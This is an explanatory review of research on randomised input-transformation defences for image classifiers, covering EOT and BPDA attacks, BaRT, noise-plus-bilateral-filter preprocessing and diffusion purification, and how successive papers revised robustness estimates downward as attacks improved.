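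EOT deals with random filters. The attacker draws the random filter t several times, computes a gradient for each draw, and follows the average:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

For example, four draws might give gradients of +3, −2, +4 and −1 for the same pixel. An attacker who saw only the second draw would lower the pixel, but the average is +1, so raising it is better. If the chain also contains rounding, the attacker uses BPDA within each draw and then averages the gradients.

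### The first test

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* argued that a strong filter should be both non-differentiable and random, and that median smoothing is a weak defence because an attacker can compute a gradient through it. The two filters it favoured meet both criteria. Total variance minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs, choosing at random among the ten closest matches for each patch.

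The paper also combined these filters with random cropping and averaged the predictions. With ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the combination scored 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points higher than quilting alone under four attacks that ignored the filters. It also scored 2.1 points higher on unattacked pictures, so the gain looks like an ordinary improvement in accuracy rather than added protection.

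Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack cropping, BPDA with a slope of 1 to attack rounding and JPEG compression, and both techniques to attack the two filters that the original paper favoured. Accuracy with the strongest filter fell to 0% at the smallest distortion that paper had considered. However, they broke each filter separately, and relied on earlier work by He and colleagues for the view that a combination is seldom much stronger than its strongest filter.

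Athalye and colleagues broke one short random chain, which resizes the picture to a random size and then adds random borders. Its designers had attacked a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced accuracy to 0.0% within the usual limit of 8/255, even when a picture counted as broken only if the system mislabelled it all ten times. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on spoiled gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

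Later tests showed that attackers hardly needed EOT against these early defences. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated several of the attacks with only one random draw per step in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Against the filters from *Countering Adversarial Images*, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of pictures with 1,000 gradient calculations, compared with 100% for the EOT version with 30,000. Against random resizing and padding, 200 calculations were enough for 100%. Each step uses a new draw, so taking many steps averages over the draws even without EOT.

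Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a spoiled gradient:

- A single-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no distortion limit still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a random defence can show none of the signs on the list and still appear robust because it spoils the gradient.

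### The argument for long random chains

If an attacker can easily average over a few random choices, the defender can add more. Choosing ten filters from a pool of 25 and putting them in order gives about 12 trillion possible chains, before counting the random strength of each filter. An attack tuned to one chain should fail against the next one drawn.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) proposes placing an autoencoder, a small network trained to remove noise, before the classifier and at each of its seven convolutional layers, and switching each one on or off at random. The paper gives the number of arrangements as 64, although eight on-off choices give 2⁸ = 256. If attacks did not transfer between arrangements, an image designed for one of 64 would meet that arrangement once in 64 attempts on average.

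Their own measurements show why counting arrangements is misleading. They tested a smaller network on MNIST, with three positions for autoencoders, and used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to design images against the version with all three switched on. These images also succeeded 77.5% to 95.9% of the time against the three other arrangements that cleaned the input, but at most 0.3% of the time against the three that did not. For this attack, the seven arrangements behaved roughly like two. Success rates had a correlation of 0.997 with the similarity of the arrangements' gradients.

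The number of possible chains does not directly affect EOT. If σ measures how much the gradient varies from one random chain to another, the typical error after averaging m draws is σ/√m, so for the same σ, 12 trillion chains are no harder to average over than 64. A larger pool helps the defence only if it increases σ, and even then it may only slow the attacker's search.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

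In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried the idea on ImageNet. Their defence, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including colour reduction, added noise and changes to the picture's frequency components. It applies up to ten of them to each picture, one after another, choosing the transformations and their settings at random. Raff and colleagues chose transformations that attackers could already defeat one at a time, so any strength had to come from combining them.

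*Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that an undefended ResNet-50 classified 0.0% of attacked images correctly. With BaRT, accuracy on attacked images rose to 16% with five transformations and 36% with ten, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 65%. The paper's widely quoted "24x" improvement compares the 36% with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network that had a different architecture, so much of the improvement reflects that network's low accuracy.

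The BaRT team tried to rule out gradient masking. They trained networks to imitate the filters for BPDA and averaged over as many as 40 draws per step for EOT. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers, which they presented as a further advantage, comparing it to cryptography. But Athalye and colleagues had already argued that taking ten times as long to attack does not make a defence more robust. The comparison with cryptography is also weak, because a good cipher relies on a problem that people have tried for decades to solve faster, while the time needed to attack BaRT depended on how efficient the first attacks were.

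### Better gradients for the same chains

Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined BaRT in 2022 and rebuilt it because the original code and weights were not public. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Each chain contained ten transformations. BaRT is both a serial and a parallel defence because it combines the outputs of several random chains.

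The experiments kept the defence the same and changed only how the attacker computed the gradient. The table gives accuracy for BaRT with nearly all its filters and for a version with only the 21 filters that have usable gradients. In the last row, the attacker still has to use trained imitations of the few filters in the larger version that have no usable gradient.

| Gradient used by the attacker | Nearly all filters | 21 differentiable filters |
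|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Slope of 1 for every filter | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient where available | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The second version is the clearest evidence of gradient masking. An attacker could have computed its exact gradient, but attacks using trained imitations of the filters made it look 39 points more robust than it was. Even attacks that treated the filters as if they did nothing worked better than those using the imitations. The filters without usable gradients added no measurable protection, since accuracy under the best attack was about the same with and without them.

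Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Each pixel in the imitation network's output depends only on input pixels up to about 11 places away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224 × 224 picture much further. Training may also have produced a poor imitation. In a chain, most of the networks receive pictures that other filters have already distorted during an attack, although they were trained on unfiltered ones. Errors also accumulate, so if each of ten imitations kept 80% of the useful signal, only about 11% would remain at the end.

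### Making the gradient less noisy

BaRT's designers had not explained their choice of filters and settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues next tried to build the best random chain they could. They used an automated search to tune each filter's strength, or how often it was applied, for the highest accuracy under attack. The final Imagenette version drew 14 transformations from 18 types and averaged the classifier's probabilities over 20 random chains. They also replaced the hard rounding inside JPEG compression and colour reduction with a smooth curve, so exact gradients were available throughout and randomness was the only remaining obstacle to gradient attacks.

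| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| New attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The new attack still averages over random draws, but it makes the draws agree more. For a smooth, well-behaved problem, the error after T steps is roughly proportional to

1/T + σ/√T,

where σ is again the noise in the gradient. The second term shrinks slowly, so halving it takes four times as many steps or half the noise. Real attacks on neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind this formula, but the experiments fitted its prediction. The attacks with the least noisy gradients were also the strongest.

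The first change used the same filter order for every draw within a step. Blurring before adding noise gives a different gradient from adding noise before blurring, so the gradients from ten draws in ten different orders partly cancel out. With a shared order, the attacker averages only over the filters' settings. The gradient is biased, because it represents one order at a time, but less noisy. This change alone reduced accuracy under EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%, so a good part of the apparent protection from random ordering came from noise in the attacker's gradient estimate.

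The variance of the gradient's signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, where 1 would mean the signs were as unpredictable as coin tosses. If all pixels behaved alike, about 59% of draws would agree on whether to raise or lower a given pixel at a variance of 0.97, and about 62% at 0.94. Even a small increase in agreement can add up over many pixels and hundreds of steps.

The second change was to the loss. Ordinary EOT computes a separate loss for each chain and then averages the losses. When the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, the usual loss has a gradient close to zero, so the chains that the attacker most needs to fool contribute the least to the gradient. The new attack uses the classifier's raw scores, which do not level off when the classifier is confident. It averages these scores over the chains and then increases the lead of the highest-scoring wrong label over the correct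 one.

Sitawarin and colleagues then borrowed a technique from research on transfer attacks, which are built on known models to fool unknown ones. Their problem is similar because an attacker who sees ten random chains wants an image that also fools unseen chains. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds a correction to its input, so the gradient can travel back through the correction or straight past it. The skip gradient method halves the part that goes through each correction. The direct route carries simpler features, which tend to transfer better. With 800 steps of 10 draws, the new loss reduced accuracy to 58.26%, and adding the skip gradient method reduced it further to 51.68%. Three other transfer techniques did not help consistently.

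The last change was to use momentum, a running total of recent gradients. Random errors in successive steps tend to cancel out, while any consistent direction builds up. A single running total worked well only if the attacker chose carefully how quickly to discount older gradients, so the attack kept six totals with different discount rates and followed their average. Momentum made the largest difference. With momentum but the old loss, accuracy fell to 23%. With the new loss and the skip gradient method but no momentum, it fell only to 51%. All the changes together reduced it to 6.34%. These experiments used different settings, so the separate gains cannot be added together.

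More draws do not fix a poorly designed attack. Under ordinary EOT, accuracy was almost the same with 5 draws per step (74.81%) as with 20 (76.06%). With the new loss and the skip gradient method, going from 5 to 20 draws reduced accuracy from 66.93% to 59.61%. A tester who only added draws to ordinary EOT could have wrongly concluded that the defence was robust.

### Why AutoAttack missed most of it

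AutoAttack performed worst of all the attacks on this defence. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it stops as soon as the system mislabels the picture. Stopping early saves time against an ordinary classifier, but a random defence may mislabel a picture on one draw and label it correctly on the next, so the attacker should keep going until most draws give the wrong label.

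AutoAttack left 77.34% accuracy on Imagenette, even when a single mistake at any point during the attack was enough to count a picture as broken. Its setting for random defences, which takes 20 draws per step, was even less effective than the standard one. An AutoAttack score for a random chain, including one that mixes noise with bilateral filtering, is therefore weak evidence of robustness without a second attack designed for randomness.

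*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a clearer target. It treats the defended system as the average of the classifier's outputs over all random draws:

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

where T is the random filter. F itself is not random, so it either mislabels an image or does not. The tester should take enough draws to estimate F accurately before counting an attack as successful. The paper notes that researchers typically used only 10 to 30.

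Systems that choose at random between networks have had similar problems. Some pairs of networks had looked much more robust than a single adversarially trained network when tested with an adaptive PGD attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* re-tested them with an attack designed for such pairs, and they did worse than the single network.

### How much robustness remained

On CIFAR-10, random chains gave some protection against the new attack. The tuned defence kept 29.91% accuracy, while an ordinary network had none. Two adversarially trained networks did considerably better, with 45.30% and 46.89%, at about the same clean accuracy. On Imagenette, they scored 37.10% and 33.19%, compared with 6.34% for the random chains. All these figures are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them.

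These results do not show that the full chain, which mixes kinds of filter, is harder to fool than noise filters alone. On Imagenette, noise filters alone left 8.35% accuracy under a version of the new attack with only 200 steps. Lossy compression left 3.56%, geometric changes left 0.83%, and blurring, colour changes, edge detection and stylisation each left 0%. The full chain left slightly less than the noise filters, 6.34%, but it faced a stronger attack and had a higher clean accuracy, 89.04% compared with 80.93% for the noise filters.

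Random chains also make adversarial training harder, because the attacks used during training rely on the same noisy gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the tuned defence with 50 steps of their attack per picture, about five times the usual number. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose to 41.30%, still less than adversarial training achieved without the chains. On Imagenette it reached only 8.68%. The attack needs more than 1,000 steps to approach its full strength, which would be too slow to repeat throughout training.

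Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a list of yes-or-no comparisons to fixed cutoffs. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. Adding the encoding made the network less robust because the training had used a weak attack.

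### Training the classifier to ignore the filters

Gao and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt random filters. Heavy random filtering makes an ordinary classifier inaccurate, so developers retrain it on filtered pictures. Retraining teaches the classifier to give the same answer whatever the filter does:

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every random draw t.

A classifier that met this condition perfectly would give the same output with or without the filter, so any image that fooled it without the filter would also fool it with the filter. Gao and colleagues prove, for a simple classification problem, that a random filter protects a classifier less as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the filter.

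In the paper's example, each image is a single number. One class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier checks whether the number is positive. The filter adds random noise with an average of +1. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift the number by 0.5.

| System | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all |
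|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, adjusted classifier, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column measures robustness as Gao and colleagues do, counting only the examples that the system classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as adjustment and voting restore clean accuracy. By the usual definition of robust accuracy, shown in the last column, the noise never helps. The system looks more robust in the third column only because it makes more mistakes without an attack.

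They found a similar pattern with real pictures when they applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette pictures and attacked the classifier before and after retraining. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Their test did not cover BaRT's full chains of ten, so it does not directly contradict the earlier scores. It still suggests that some of the protection came from the classifier's failure to cope with filtered pictures, a weakness that developers try to eliminate.

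The trade-off is weaker when the noise removes information that the classifier cannot recover. Gaussian noise lost some of its protection after retraining, but much less than the BaRT filters did. EOT also became useful at a high noise level, where the attack produced a chosen wrong label for 40.3% of pictures with 10 draws per step and 34.8% with one, using the same number of gradient calculations. Gao and colleagues accept that randomised smoothing still gives a valid guarantee. They also expect random filters to hinder attackers who can send only a few queries. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) included BaRT in tests against black-box attackers.

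In the experience of Tramèr and colleagues, adding randomness to an existing defence seldom helps unless the randomness is central to how the defence works. Guesmi and Shafique attribute BaRT's weakness to its filters having similar gradients, not to a lack of randomness.

### Long chains that remove noise

Some newer defences use diffusion models. They add noise to the input and then use a trained network to remove it over many small steps, most of which add fresh randomness. This is in effect a long random chain in front of the classifier, and estimates of its robustness have also fallen as attacks have improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) traces the results for DiffPure, the best-known example, on CIFAR-10. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack. Two later groups computed more accurate gradients and measured 46.84% and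 45.83%. Another group also controlled the randomness the attacker faced and measured 16.8%.

Yuezhang and Wei found that the chain makes similar pictures more alike rather than restoring the original picture. With the random draws held fixed, a group of slightly different versions of one picture shrank from an L2 radius of about 1.00 to 0.24. In one test, filtering increased the average L2 distance between attacked pictures and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64. Chains that shrank such groups more were also more robust with the randomness fixed, which is good evidence that part of the protection is real.

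They attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove, but part of it may not be masking. An attacker who does not know the random draws in advance needs one image that works for most of them, and for some pictures no such image may exist within the limit. The gap of about 29 points between 45.83% and 16.8% could therefore include both real protection against an attacker who gets one attempt and adversarial images that the search missed.

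## Can filters that work in different ways add up to more?

Combining filters should help most when each one stops attacks that the other misses. Stalder and colleagues make the strongest recent case for such a combination. They add Gaussian noise to an image and then apply a bilateral filter many times, both when training the network and when using it. They argue that the adversarial regions that defeat noise differ in shape from those that defeat filtering, so an attacker needs an unusual region to beat both.

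### Thin regions and thick regions

The images within the attacker's L2 limit r form a ball around the original picture. The network mislabels some images in this ball that a person would still label correctly. Stalder and colleagues call the total size of the region these images occupy the adversarial volume. They keep this volume fixed and work out which shape of the region would make each defence fail.

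A denoising filter pulls an altered picture back towards the original. If it halves every change, an attacker with a limit of 8 can get a change of only 4 through to the classifier. The attack then works only if the adversarial region comes within 4 of the original. A thin region, like a needle pointing at the picture from the edge of the ball, can reach that close with very little volume. If the filter multiplies changes by λ, the needle must have a length of (1 − λ)r, so an attack can succeed when

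V > (1 − λ) · r · S,

where V is the adversarial volume and S is the size of the needle's cross-section. S depends on how sharply the network's decision boundary can bend.

Noise moves the altered picture in a random direction. Almost any movement takes it out of a needle-shaped region, and the network then gives the correct label. A picture in the middle of a thick, round region is more likely to stay inside. Noise is therefore least effective against thick regions, but these can lie at the edge of the ball, where a filter would pull the picture out of them.

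For images in a region to remain adversarial after both noise and filtering, the region must be thick and close to the original picture. Some of its volume must form a tunnel inwards from the edge, and the rest must form a thick part at the end.

### How far the geometry applies

The tunnel leaves less volume for the thick part, but for real pictures this barely changes the thick part's width. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so these regions have 3,072 dimensions, and the radius of a ball in that many dimensions hardly depends on its volume. Even if the tunnel used 99% of the volume, the remaining 1% could fill a ball with a radius only 0.15% smaller than that of a ball filling the whole volume. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a large gain from combining filters unless the tunnel needs nearly all the volume.

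The theory also describes an ideal filter, which leaves genuine pictures unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. Stalder and colleagues accept that every real filter changes genuine pictures. Real filters also let some deviations through. For example, if an attacker brightens every pixel equally, a bilateral filter passes on the whole change, as a simple blur does. λ is 1 in that direction, so the attacker needs no tunnel.

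The noise in the experiments also moves nearly every picture far outside the ball that the theory analyses. It has a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 46 brightness steps, and moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an L2 distance of about 9.9, while an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can move it by at most 1.74. Stalder and colleagues also train the network on noisy, filtered pictures, which changes the decision boundary that the theory treats as fixed. The geometry is a reason to try the combination, but only experiments can establish whether it works.

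### Tests on an ordinary network

Stalder and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The perturbation limits were about 8/255 for the L-infinity attacks and 0.51 for the L2 attack. The filter ran ten times per picture unless the table gives another number.

| Defence | No attack | L-infinity, single draws | L-infinity with EOT | L2 |
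|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 54.1 |
| Noise, then filter 50 times | 67.4 | 47.3 | 30.8 | 65.1 |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

The bilateral filter did almost nothing alone against the L-infinity attacks, although *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) concluded that it was an effective defence even as a simple preprocessing step. But noise followed by the filter clearly beat either one alone under EOT. Adding the filter raised accuracy from 12.0% to 18.9% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point.

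However, the attack was weak because it averaged only two random draws at each of its 50 steps, although the noise was almost six times as large as the biggest change the attacker could make. Even so, averaging two draws and taking more steps than the single-draw attack cut the accuracy with noise alone from 25.5% to 12.0%. More draws would probably have reduced the other scores too.

### Gains larger than the sum

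Under EOT, the filter alone added 1.0 point and noise alone added 11.8, a total of 12.8, but the two together added 18.7. Stalder and colleagues call this gain "supralinear" and found the same pattern for four of the five attacks they tested. They take this as support for the idea that noise and filtering stop different attacks.

When accuracy under attack starts near zero, two defences together can gain more than the sum of their separate gains for a simpler reason. Suppose an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps, and the smallest change that fools the undefended network varies evenly from 1 to 5 steps across the pictures. A filter that raises this minimum by 2 steps puts it between 3 and 7, so accuracy is still 0%. Noise that raises it by 4 steps puts it between 5 and 9, which makes a quarter of the pictures safe. Both defences together raise it by 6 steps, to between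 7 and 11, which makes three quarters of the pictures safe. The combined gain is 75 points and the separate gains total 25, although each defence adds the same number of steps as it did alone.

The other results fit this explanation. Against the L2 attack, where each defence had a clear effect alone, the combination gained 57.2 points, slightly less than the 58.9 points from adding the separate gains. The supralinear gain is therefore poor evidence for the geometry, but the combination is no less useful, because the extra pictures are still safe from the attack tested.

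Stalder and colleagues also tested on Imagenet10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, with a limit of about 4/255 and stronger noise. Under EOT, accuracy was 11.5% without a defence, 28.1% with the filter alone and 36.1% with noise alone. Noise followed by the filter reached 37.1%, and the filter followed by noise reached 39.1%. The standard deviations were 2 to 3 points, so the combinations may be no better than noise alone.

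Noise and filtering seem to have protected mostly the same pictures in this set of photographs. The researchers suggest instead that each method worked so well alone that there was little left to gain, but that seems less likely because clean accuracy was above 85%, which left nearly 50 points of room for improvement.

It is also unclear whether the noise should be added before or after filtering. Filtering last should help clean accuracy, but adding the noise last may disrupt the attack more, and it is unclear from the theory which effect is larger. Adding the noise first did better by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 under EOT. Adding it last did better by 2 points on Imagenet10, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

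### Adding the filters to adversarial training

An ordinary network with noise and 50 filter passes still did worse under EOT than one with fast adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues therefore combined their preprocessor with full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using Wide Residual Networks (WRNs) of several sizes. The numbers in each network's name give its depth and width. An epoch is one pass through the training data. All figures are percentages at 8/255.

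| Network | Preprocessor | No attack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | No | 87.44 | 58.28 | – |
| | Yes | 86.32 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | No | 88.96 | 61.60 | – |
| | Yes | 88.24 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | No | 90.12 | 64.40 | – |
| | Yes | 90.52 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | No | 93.04 | 71.41 | – |
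| | Yes | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

The last column should be compared with the ordinary AutoAttack scores of the networks without the preprocessor, because those networks involve no randomness. Measured this way, the gains are between 1.6 and 6.5 points, with the smallest for the largest network. These tests are much better than the earlier MNIST experiment with rounding and adversarial training, because the attacker in that experiment did not know about the filter.

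The comparison for the largest network is not controlled, because Stalder and colleagues took its baseline from an earlier paper that trained on 150 million artificial images, while they used 50 million. The smaller training set may have limited their network's performance, and they give it as one reason for the lower clean accuracy. Their network scored 74.32%, slightly above the previous best model's 73.71%, but fell to 73.00% with EOT. The previous best model also had a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

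These experiments used only the full preprocessor, so they cannot show whether an adversarially trained network benefits from noise, filtering or both. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn similar filtering, in which case the preprocessor mainly speeds up training. The preprocessor adds little computation, since ten passes of the filter take about 3.6 million arithmetic operations on a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 1.69 billion for the smallest network.

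### Is part of the gain gradient masking?

Stalder and colleagues also designed their own attack, TABPDA, to get around gradient masking caused by the preprocessor's random noise. It runs the picture through the bilateral filters without the noise and uses the resulting gradient. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so the noise-free filtered picture should be the preprocessor's average output.

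That would hold for an ordinary blur but not for a bilateral filter, whose weights depend on the pixels' colours. Adding noise makes two neighbouring pixels of the same colour differ by about 0.25 per channel, and the first filter pass treats differences much above 0.1 as an edge. The filter therefore often does not average such pixels when noise is present, although it would without the noise. This means the attacker is using the gradient of a filter that smooths the picture differently from the real one.

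On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks still did at least 5.5 points better with the preprocessor than without it under TABPDA at the standard distortion limit. At larger distortions, the advantage had been much bigger under other attacks, but TABPDA removed most of it. Stalder and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra advantage came from gradient masking by the bilateral filter, and they attribute much of the remaining gain to real robustness.

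The Imagenet10 results suggest that TABPDA is too weak an attack to show whether combining different kinds of filter gives more protection. TABPDA, which takes only ten steps, left higher accuracy than EOT on all five systems, including the undefended network (16.1% against 11.5%). That network had no noise or filter to get around, so TABPDA's search itself was worse than EOT's.

AutoAttack with EOT is not a safe substitute either, since it greatly overestimated the robustness of a random chain that a stronger attack by Sitawarin and colleagues almost completely defeated. The adversarially trained networks are unlikely to lose as much accuracy, because they have some robustness without the filters, but a much smaller overestimate would erase a gain of 1.6 to 6.5 points.

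A better test would average many draws per step, carry momentum from one step to the next, and keep going after the first mistake. It could also treat each bilateral filter as having a slope of 1. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this approximation works fairly well for averaging, Gaussian blurring and JPEG compression. Stalder and colleagues ran all the published tests described here themselves, so an independent attack would be especially useful.

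### Noise followed by a learned denoiser

Diffusion purification uses the same two ingredients, but a trained network takes the place of the bilateral filter. It first mixes the picture x with random noise ε,

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where a smaller α means more noise. Its designers expected the noise to drown out the attacker's change and the diffusion model to return something close to a natural picture. This is nearer to the ideal filter in the theory of Stalder and colleagues than any bilateral filter is.

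Testing that claim was difficult because computing an exact gradient through a hundred or more denoising steps normally takes too much memory. The original tests of DiffPure used the adjoint method, which saves memory by estimating the gradient with a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) named vanishing or exploding gradients and the large amount of randomness as further obstacles for AutoAttack.

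Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a version of the process with fewer denoising steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing, which stores the picture after each step and recalculates the rest when needed. This gives the exact gradient with little memory but takes roughly twice as long. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on about 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, with the same type of classifier.

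| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy under attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Smooth substitute | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened process | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT | Exact | 43.53% | Du and colleagues |

DiffPure therefore looked almost twice as robust under the least suitable attack as under the best one. BPDA did badly because it treats the purifier's slope as 1, a poor approximation for a diffusion model, which substantially changes even clean pictures. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients with PGD and EOT, and found that increasing the steps or draws beyond its settings did not strengthen the attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a newer purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overrate diffusion defences but still reports AutoAttack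 scores, with full gradients, for comparison with adversarial training.

Small programming errors can also spoil an apparently exact gradient. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that some checkpointing code rounded the time of each denoising step slightly differently in the backward pass. Over DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error grew as large as the gradient.

MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input picture only to guide the denoising, had a worse problem. Its original tests left out the gradient that passes through this guidance and showed about 92% accuracy under attack. When later tests included that gradient, accuracy was below 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

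Kassis and colleagues argue that these failures follow from how purification works. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who follows the exact gradient can steer it into producing pictures that the classifier mislabels, even if the denoising alters the attacker's original change.

Keeping the picture conflicts with removing the attack. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses guidance to keep its output similar to the input. When Lee and Kim turned this guidance off, clean accuracy was 87.70% and accuracy under attack was 38.44%. GDMP's usual guidance raised clean accuracy to 89.96% but reduced accuracy under attack to 24.06%. With a version of the guidance that preserved the picture's structure more closely, clean accuracy was 93.75% and accuracy under attack was 6.88%.

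Lee and Kim also tried purifying each picture eight times in a row, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. This raised accuracy under attack to 55.82%, compared with DiffPure's 46.84%, but the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.01%. The gain from repetition is less certain than the DiffPure result because the full chain was too long to compute an exact gradient, so Lee and Kim had to attack it through shortened versions.

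### A purifier can weaken an adversarially trained network

The DiffPure paper reported that purification and adversarial training worked better together. Lee and Kim tested this with better gradients and found that purification lowered the scores of two adversarially trained networks. One scored 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with a moderate amount of noise and denoising, and 52.97% with more. The other scored 55.32% without purification, and 54.02% and 51.52% with it.

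One plausible reason is that the networks had learned to withstand small adversarial changes, not the larger changes that the purifier makes. Stalder and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the network with the noise and filter in place, so their preprocessor may well do better. But Lee and Kim's result shows that adding a defence to a robust network can reduce its robustness, and that an attack with poor gradients can make the reduction look like a gain.

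### Voting over several purified copies

Because purification is random, a system can purify the same picture many times and combine the results. Lee and Kim found that this raised clean accuracy, by 8.17 points in one setting with 40 copies, but left accuracy under attack about the same. Later experiments gave different results for accuracy under attack.

Du and colleagues designed and saved the adversarial images before testing them. They then tested each image using either the classifier's scores for one purified copy or its average scores over 50 purified copies. The simpler diffusion purifier in the table uses a fixed sequence of denoising steps.

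| Defence | Attack | One copy | Average over 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L-infinity, 8/255 | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure | L2, 0.5 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| Simpler diffusion purifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Simpler diffusion purifier | L2, 0.5 | 64.71% | 68.23% |

Using more copies strengthens whatever answer most copies already give. If each copy of a picture has a 70% chance of the correct label, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of many copies is right almost always. If the chance is 40%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore helps against weaker attacks, which leave most copies correct, but makes an attack more reliable if it causes most copies to be mislabelled.

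Kassis and colleagues found larger benefits. They attacked 256 CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255 and measured how often the majority label was correct and how often every copy was classified correctly.

| Purified copies | DiffPure, majority correct | DiffPure, all correct | GDMP, majority correct | GDMP, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
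| 10 | 39.45% | 17.19% | 16.8% | 7.03% |
| 128 | 47.72% | 17.58% | 32.81% | 5.47% |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how they counted successes. Kassis and colleagues checked the defence at every step of the attack, up to 100 times, and stopped as soon as it failed. With one copy per check, an image that fools the system on 2% of draws would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 checks. Voting removes most of this effect of chance, so accuracy rises even if the image is no harder to make. Du and colleagues tested the finished images with fresh noise, which better represents an attacker who gets one attempt. When they retested images from DiffAttack this way, accuracy was 55.49% with one copy and 61.57% with 50. The original paper had reported 46.88%.

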